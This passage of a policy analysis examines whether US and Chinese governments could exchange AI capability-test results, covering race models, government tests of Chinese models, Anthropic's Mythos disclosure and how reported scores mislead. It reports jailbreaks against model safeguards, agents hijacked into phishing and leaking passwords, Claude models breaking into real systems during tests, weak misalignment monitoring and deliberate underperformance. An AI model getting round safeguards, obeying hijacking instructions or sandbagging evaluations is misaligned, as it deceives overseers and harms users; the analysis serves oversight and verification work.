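Some invented figures show how the two effects compete. Suppose speeding up does the competitor an expected harm of 3, and its benefit is 10 if the sender has made a breakthrough and 2 if it hasn't. Speeding up is then worthwhile if the chance of a breakthrough is above one in eight. If proof of danger raises the expected harm to 6, the chance must be above one in two. The proof therefore makes the competitor more cautious, unless it also convinces the competitor that a breakthrough is more likely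 than not.

Ding assumes that the competitor can still catch up. If the sender's lead were too large to close, signs of further progress would discourage the competitor, much as a large known lead does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Ding also finds that the most advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often, because they lose the most when a rival speeds up. If the same were true of governments, a voluntary exchange would tend to leave out the most important results.

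Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even though some of them speed up the rival. This reduction is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory has outside rewards for reporting, and a diplomatic bargain could be such a reward. Adding a confidential channel with a narrower audience can make each public warning much less likely to speed up the rival. An exchange between Washington and Beijing could not gain this benefit, because the rival is the intended recipient.

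Ding's warning proves only that a danger exists. A score such as 14 break-ins out of 40 gives a rival more information about the sender's position in the race, because it directly measures how capable the sender's model is. How much a result reveals about danger and how much about position also depends on which capability the test measures. A model that evaded its own operators would be a warning to any country building something similar. A model that was good at breaking into computers would mainly alarm the country whose computers it might attack, and that country might respond by building a model that was better at breaking in.

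News of danger would also be most useful to a country that was behind, since the leader would already have seen the danger in its own tests. But the country would learn from the same result that it was behind, and in a close race that could cancel the caution prompted by the danger.

There is little direct evidence of how competitors respond to either kind of news. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That is a clear example of a company hurrying after news of a rival's position, but it concerned mathematics, not a dangerous capability. Ding could not establish whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Mythos model changed OpenAI's release schedule.

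Some researchers doubt that news of danger would be enough to slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a government expects its rival to press on regardless, it faces much the same catastrophe whether it races or not, so its decision depends only on who would get there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Both arguments are weaker if each government has good reason to think that the other would also slow down.

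### Two governments and several companies

In the race models, each competitor chooses its own speed and precautions. In the United States and China, companies make many of those choices, and they also compete with others in their own country. News that China was far behind might reassure the White House, but it would do little to reassure an American company whose closest competitor was also American.

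The number of competitors can matter more than what they know about each other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues with m = e = 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the average risk from 67% to 83%, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. But extra teams can lower the risk when capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

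The simple models also assume away one mistake that an exchange might correct. At a Nash equilibrium, each team correctly predicts how careful the other will be. But Sheehan worries that each country will assume the other has abandoned safety unless it hears otherwise. In the model, with a known lead of 0.3 and an e of 0.5, the leader should choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If it wrongly believed that the laggard was taking no precautions, it would cut its own safety to 0.3 to be sure of winning, and the risk would rise to 70%. News about the rival's safety practices could prevent this, even if neither side disclosed a capability score.

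Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's precautions, but a country that comes second can still cause a disaster with its own AI system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter, both sides generally became less careful, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but received only part of the benefit. The race models also fix each side's resources in advance. A real government that learned it was behind could spend more or build more data centres, as the United States did with missiles and satellites.

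The simplest models also leave out time. Each team chooses once, so it can use information about its rival only to decide how much risk to take. In a race that lasts for years, it can also use the information to reward its rival's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that stops holding back can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a stronger argument for exchanging results regularly, and before release, than anything in the simplest models.

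But greater openness does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. When trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, both firms may stop at once, but faster detection can at first undermine that outcome because each firm would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Exchanging results once a year might therefore be worse than not exchanging them, while exchanging them every month might help a great deal. Nobody has worked out how frequent the exchanges would need to be for AI.

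Finally, the race models treat disclosure as a switch from knowing nothing about the rival to knowing everything. American and Chinese officials already have estimates of what each other's AI models can do. A new test result would affect the race only to the extent that it changed those estimates, so its effect depends on how accurate they already were.

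## What each country already learns about the other's models

American officials can learn a great deal about Chinese models without an exchange, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best ones. Chinese officials can learn less about American models, because the best ones are closed. Neither government can easily test models that the other country's developers have not yet released.

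### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several leading Chinese models and published the results. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

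DeepSeek's safeguards were also much weaker. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also ran the models as assistants with access to software tools and tried to divert them with hostile instructions. The DeepSeek assistants were 12 times as likely to follow them as the American ones, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

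Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The lead looked smaller nine months later, when the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. The table compares GLM-5.2 with three stronger American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two from Anthropic. Scores are percentages.

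| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking flaws in the Chrome browser's software (ExploitBench) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| Difficult capture-the-flag tasks (CTF-Archive) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Advanced school mathematics (SMT 2025) | 98 | 96 | 99 | 95 |

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Its defences against hijacking were better, and no publicly known hijacking attack succeeded.

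CAISI could investigate so thoroughly because it had downloaded the model's weights. It ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or substitute a more cautious version. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It could also have removed the model's refusals, but chose not to.

Testers can do less before a developer publishes the weights. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

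Given 41 flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The strongest models achieved it for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no defenders.

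Private researchers can run such tests too. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the American research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

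American findings about Chinese models don't necessarily convince Chinese readers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that DeepSeek-R1 had scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%. It urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 published a translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), with an introduction that warns that the report does not represent objective fact and treats the alleged threats as material for lobbying Washington to suppress China. Even for models that anyone can download, an exchange could add results from China's own institutes, which Chinese officials would find harder to dismiss.

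### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese institutions also test American models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. The laboratory tested models from both countries for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattack, deception and self-copying, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The models it tested are now well behind the frontier.

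Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, started a risk-monitoring platform in November 2025. It tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from Chinese, American and European developers.

For closed American models, both organisations can only query the versions that the developers offer customers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and they can close the account of anyone they catch getting round the restriction. The public versions also have filters that block many dangerous requests, whereas CAISI measured the hacking ability of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with those filters turned off.

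American companies partly make up for this by publishing system cards, long documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests, results and safeguards. A system card can give Chinese readers scores for abilities they could not test themselves, but the company decides which tests to include and how much detail to give.

CAISI's publications also disclose American results. Its report on GLM-5.2 gives scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. ExploitBench is a public benchmark, so Chinese developers can run it on their own models and compare the results with Mythos Preview's 57%. Z.ai later published an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3. Something like an exchange of results on this one test therefore already takes place in public, without an agreement and without either side checking the other's work.

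### Estimates of the gap

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models between about two and eight months behind American ones. In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On 3 December, Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

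These estimates concern different models and abilities. Raschka used an index of general ability, and Barry used one for hacking. Epoch AI's general index showed an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Chinese models aren't always furthest behind in hacking, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the leading open-weight models through most of 2025.

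The measured gap also depends on the choice of questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Training on the public questions may have raised some scores, and developers can choose which results to advertise. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

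CAISI combines its tests using item response theory, a method also used in school examinations. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and adjusts both until they best predict which models solve which tasks. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then converts the gap into months by finding when American models had reached a score similar to V4 Pro's.

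Percentages without this kind of conversion are easy to misread. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Such a figure depends on how hard the tests are. On the mathematics test in the table above, every model scored at least 95% and GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview, but on ExploitBench GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Averaging in many easy tests would make the two models look almost equal.

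The measurement date can change the lag even if the models stay the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Most of these studies also compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, so it trailed Kimi by about three months.

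An official Chinese score would do little to settle these disagreements about a published model, because American testers can already run whatever tasks they like on it. The case for an exchange is stronger for models and decisions that outsiders can't see.

### What stays hidden

All these estimates leave out models that developers use only internally. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true gap is wider than the public one if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, and narrower if they release them sooner. CFR suggests that the true gap may be widening because American companies are using AI to speed up their next models.

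Even Chinese companies that publish their weights don't do so immediately. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those 12 days, outsiders had only query access, and before that they had no access. A company could also stop publishing weights altogether, and CAISI would then lose its best source of evidence about that company's new models.

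Military models are even harder to assess, since armed forces have no commercial reason to advertise them. A military could build a system on a model that anyone can download, but testing the public version would not show what training, data or tools the military had added. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI. One annex covers Z.ai, under its former name Zhipu, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Another is classified, so American officials evidently have information about Chinese AI that public tests don't provide.

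Outside tests also can't show what a government does after a bad result. CAISI could establish that GLM-5.2 would build exploits on request, but not whether Chinese officials had known this before the release or would have delayed a more dangerous model. Chinese testers face the same problem with American models, although the press reports more often on debates within the U.S. government. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating in June how best to release two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

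An exchange would therefore add most if it covered unreleased models and included what each government did about the results.

### The missile gap

During the Cold War, the United States greatly overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force and later discovered its mistake. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build and often assumed it would build that many. A National Intelligence Estimate from early 1960 projected that 140 to 200 Soviet missiles would be on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

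In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. As more film came in, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers from 50–100 in June 1961 to 10–25 in September. Historians usually give the true figure as four, which means the missile gap was in the United States' favor.

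The discovery removed the fear of an overwhelming Soviet missile attack, but it didn't stop the American build-up. Kennedy had already expanded the missile programmes in the spring of 1961, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then the programmes had supporters in the Air Force and Congress, and a large lead was attractive in itself.

The news also affected the weaker side. In October 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric publicly announced that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones, partly to warn Khrushchev during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet leadership could no longer bluff about its strength. A year later it was secretly putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and historians count the exposed weakness among its reasons. The United States kept building and the Soviet Union took a dangerous gamble to catch up, whereas in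 the race models a large known lead tends to calm both sides.

American analysts changed their minds because of photographs they had taken themselves. If Khrushchev had announced in 1960 that he had only four launchers, they would probably have suspected a trick. Published weights give CAISI similar evidence to the photographs, because it can examine the model without relying on assurances from Z.ai or Beijing. A reported score for a secret model would be more like an announcement from Khrushchev, because CAISI would have to take it on trust.

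### The disclosure of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily announced a dangerous ability in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was keeping from the public. It described the model as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations that could use it to protect software. These organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

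Rivals had reason to wonder whether the announcement was partly advertising. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for Epoch AI, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. He was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws. CAISI's ExploitBench scores, published in July, also put Mythos Preview well ahead of the other models tested.

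The clearest effect in the United States was caution about releases. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview from the start, and in June officials were still debating its successors. That month the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months.

But concern about China was also growing. GLM-5.2 appeared during the debate, and Axios reported that its abilities had raised questions about how quickly China would close the gap. To some analysts, caution now seemed futile. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, argued that restricting a closed model made little sense when freely available ones had come so close. By November the House Homeland Security Committee was recommending that the United States build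 its own alternative to Chinese open-weight models and punish the illicit copying of American models' abilities. Those proposals responded more to Chinese progress than to Mythos Preview, but they show how far the debate had turned towards competition.

The best evidence of a reaction in China comes from Z.ai. The company published no hacking scores with GLM-5.2 in June. It published two with GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This resembled a small-scale Project Glasswing. Z.ai may have copied the idea or been alarmed by its own test results, but either way it had started to treat hacking ability as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights.

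The delay was short, and the safeguards on the released model were weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic is a competitor, so it has an interest in that comparison. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that open models with hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

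It is harder to show that Mythos Preview made Chinese developers hurry. GLM-5.3 came out only about four months later, but Chinese models had been catching up in hacking before the announcement. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the two models for which UK AISI measured a narrower gap, came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, too soon for the news to have influenced its training. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to improve their models' programming, which tends to improve hacking too. Separating the effect of the announcement from these other causes would require knowing when and why Z.ai changed its budget or research plans.

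It is even less clear how Chinese officials interpreted the announcement. Beijing and Washington agreed to hold the Super Intelligence Dialogue five months later, but the timing alone doesn't show that Mythos Preview influenced the agreement. The evidence so far suggests that the disclosure prompted some caution in both countries, which in Z.ai's case meant a two-week delay, and that news of Chinese progress soon gave Americans a reason to hurry.

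## Why a reported result may be wrong or misleading

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that its new model completed 14 of 40 hacking tasks, two short of the number that would delay its release. The figure could be accurate and still mislead Chinese officials. The testers may have used a version of the model other than the one in service, or failed to bring out the model's full abilities. Washington may have a stronger model that it hasn't mentioned, or may have left out less reassuring results. The 40 tasks may also have been a bad test of the threat. Each of these can happen on purpose or by accident.

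### Testing the wrong model

Developers usually have several versions of a model. A government could try to look harmless by testing an early, weaker version and reporting the score under the finished model's name, or try to impress by reporting the score of a version tuned for the test.

In April 2025 Meta publicised a second-place ranking for its new model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd. Meta mentioned in its announcement that the version it entered was experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made this clearer.

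Two honest scores for the same model can also differ because one was measured with the model's safeguards on and the other with them off. Testers often turn safeguards off to measure a model's full hacking ability, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls standard practice. A score with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could do with the model, while a score with them off is closer to what the American government could do, since it could ask the developer for an unrestricted version. Chinese officials would need to know which kind of score they had received.

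### Leaving out the strongest model

Both governments would have reasons to keep quiet about their best models. Either might hide a lead so that its rival doesn't speed up, or refuse to discuss military models. A company might also not tell its government about a new model, and the government would then unknowingly omit it.

Nobody can count undeclared models, but companies do reserve some strong models for internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to 15 July 2026 and includes an internal-only model, Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily on 14 August, and SiliconANGLE reported it the same day in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A rival relying on the report would not have learned about any stronger model that Anthropic finished in the month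 after the cut-off date.

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. All four companies are American, and METR had no power to make them take part.

An exchange would also need a rule about when in its training a model must be reported. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and without such a rule, a government could honestly leave out an unfinished model that was already stronger than any it had listed.

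### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation can be deliberate or accidental. Testers who want a reassuring result can stop early, withhold a useful tool or allow one attempt where an attacker would make a hundred. Even testers who want an accurate result can miss a technique that nobody has discovered yet. Models may also score below their true ability.

A model's score can depend heavily on the tools and computing power it uses. In July 2025 the American company xAI reported that its Grok 4 model scored 25.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and 44.4% with tools and several copies of the model working in parallel. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power.

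Neither test measures a dangerous ability, but a much smaller improvement could change a decision about a dangerous model. The hypothetical American model scored 35%, five percentage points below the danger threshold.

Chinese officials couldn't correct the American score by a standard amount, because the effect of letting a model process more text varies too much. It barely helped in the hacking tests that Seah and colleagues ran.

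### Reporting only convenient results

A government can mislead its rival even if every figure it reports is accurate. It could run six tests and report only the four that went well, or describe an uncertain result more confidently than its own experts would.

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* was more definite than the private version about how much AI speeds up the company's own research, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic tracks this speedup because faster research could produce dangerous models sooner. In the public version, it wrote that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

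METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

Two careful readers of the same evidence can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If two governments exchanged only yes-or-no answers, the recipient would never see such disagreements.

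Some omissions have a legitimate purpose. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own conclusions about how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence.

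Washington would have the same reason to remove details from a report to Beijing. Chinese officials couldn't tell whether Washington had removed them to protect a secret or to hide bad news.

Companies that want to impress customers select results that make their models look more capable. DeepSeek's choice of tests, for example, made V4 Pro look much closer to American models than CAISI's broader set did.

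### Leaked tests and tests of the wrong thing

Bucknall and colleagues list overlap between training data and test data among the concerns about the reliability of evaluations. This overlap can also be deliberate or accidental. A government that wanted to look powerful could train a model on the test. A developer can do the same by accident, because the internet text used for training includes many published tests and their solutions.

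Even well-known tests can include tasks whose solutions are in a model's training data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR uses to measure how well models work on their own, have public solutions. These 64 tasks are almost certainly in the training data of frontier models. It is unclear how many of them are among the 97 HCAST tasks METR uses in its best-known benchmark.

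Other tests stop being useful because they become too easy. If a model completes all 40 tasks in a test, the score can't show whether it could have completed much harder ones. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached this point, according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) also concludes that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure.

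A test can also measure something other than the threat. For example, if the concern is an attack on a defended network, the Kimi K3 test did not measure it, because the test used an undefended practice network.

Readers may misunderstand even a sound measurement. METR's "time horizon", a popular measure of AI progress, concerns how much human labour a model can replace, as METR (2026) explains in a January post on the measure's limitations. People often take it to mean how long a model can work without help. One of the measure's creators, who wrote the post, thinks many people overstate its precision.

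### Deception and honest error

A government that understates a score to look harmless can lie more convincingly than one that overstates it to look strong. Testers can give a model too little time to finish the tasks, then hand over complete, genuine records of its failures. To overstate a score on an agreed set of tasks, they would have to show successes, either by training the model on the answers or by forging the records.

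A government might also pass on a false result without knowing it is false. American and Chinese companies build most of the models and run many of the tests, and a company eager to release a model has a reason to understate the danger when it reports to its own government.

Honest errors are common, even among testers trying to disclose bad news. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. A company that built the tests had connected them to the internet by mistake, and Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found records that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

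If the United States had reported three incidents to China in July and a fourth in August, Chinese officials might well have suspected that it had at first hidden the fourth.

According to the security blogger, Anthropic had an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, and didn't notice it at the time. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse.

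Small errors can also affect a report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as negative.

Honest errors can be more dangerous than lies in one respect. A government that lies about a test still knows the true result and can act on it. If a faulty test misses a dangerous capability, neither government knows that the model is dangerous.

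### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review shows how hard it is to judge a risk report even when the developer cooperates. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines this conclusion for METR. It is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

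Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic listed other limitations, including that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find than it expects and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

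A report that a model poses a low risk is weak evidence if the tests would probably have given the same result for a high-risk model. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an American model is equally likely to pose a high or a low risk. The tests never mistake a low risk for a high one, but they sometimes miss a high one. The United States then reports that the risk is low. The table uses invented figures to show the chance that the risk is actually high.

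| How often the tests detect a high risk | If Washington always reports honestly | If Washington hides half of the high results |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 9% | 35% |
| 40% of the time | 38% | 44% |

Honesty makes a large difference when the tests are good, but if the tests are poor, Chinese officials would still put the chance that the model is dangerous at 38% even after a completely honest report. Two hostile states would therefore need to improve their tests as well as find a way to trust each other's reports.

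Chinese officials would also start from a worse position than METR did. Anthropic chose to show its internal report to a reviewer in its own country, whereas Beijing could expect a more heavily redacted version. METR can also test many American models itself. In its May review, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the earlier report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Chinese officials would have no such evidence about an unreleased American model.

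Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. It also gave them company hardware and workspace, and gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis. It is hard to imagine either government giving six of its rival's experts similar access to a leading laboratory.

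In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for this kind of checking. She points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection applies less to a hacking score such as "14 out of 40", which is a specific claim about a specific test, than to a general judgement that the risk is low.

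### Confidence without trust

Sheehan partly answers the problem of trust by arguing that trust between the superpowers is unrealistic but also unnecessary. He thinks talks should build each side's confidence in how well the other understands the technology, its risks and the ways to reduce them, even if neither believes the other's promises.

A Chinese specialist could ask the American testers what they did when the model got stuck, which tasks they threw out and why they allowed ten attempts. Someone who had only read a prepared statement, and had not run a serious test, would soon struggle to answer in detail. The conversation could expose weak elicitation or a badly chosen test. It could also help both sides find honest mistakes, because one team may notice a fault that the other had missed.

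Discussing methods with the American testers can't show that their reported score is true. They might understand hacking tests thoroughly and still have orders to report 14 successes when the model had 24. They might also not know about a stronger model in a military laboratory, in which case even their honest answers would mislead.

Sheehan acknowledges that a serious conversation about a risk doesn't guarantee that the other side will act on it, and says each government should combine what it learns with a careful assessment of its rival's interests. A low score deserves more suspicion when the government reporting it stands to gain from appearing harmless.

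He also warns against letting China trade more safety work for looser American controls on chip exports, because he thinks a half-hearted concession wouldn't produce real progress. Such a deal would also give China a reason to report whatever test scores brought the best terms.

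## Ways to check a result without receiving the weights

Chinese officials who doubted an American score of 14 out of 40 could ask to test the model themselves, over the internet or at the developer's offices, or agree with the United States on a neutral tester. They could also ask for the test to be run in secret on a protected chip, or for a mathematical proof that a particular model earned the score. None of these methods requires the developer to give China its weights, but they can check only the models that the United States has declared.

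### Testing over the internet

Remote query access is the simplest check. The American developer opens an account for Chinese testers, who send their own tasks, connect the model to their own practice computers and count the successes. They get a score and full transcripts. Because they ran the test themselves, they know nobody stopped it early or left out bad results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes independent inspections of AI companies. Even in the most basic inspection, testers can query several versions of a model, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and see the model's written reasoning.

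Remote testers would still have to trust that they had reached the right model, because the developer could recognise the Chinese account and send its requests to a weaker one. Customers cannot detect occasional substitutions from the text alone, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving which model produced a reply. Some inexpensive checks compare a reply with traces of the model's internal activity, but the checker needs the weights to do this.

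The developer also sees every task, so the testers can't safely reuse them. The developer would also worry about allowing too many queries, because a rival can use the replies to copy a model's abilities.

### Visiting testers

Chinese testers could instead travel to the developer's offices. The developer would provide a room, computers and access to the model, and the visitors would bring their tasks. They could rerun some of the developer's own tests, try better ways of eliciting the model's capabilities, read the logs and interview the staff. Brundage and colleagues expect such a months-long inspection to expose careless testing and selective reporting. It would also give the visitors time to look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming.

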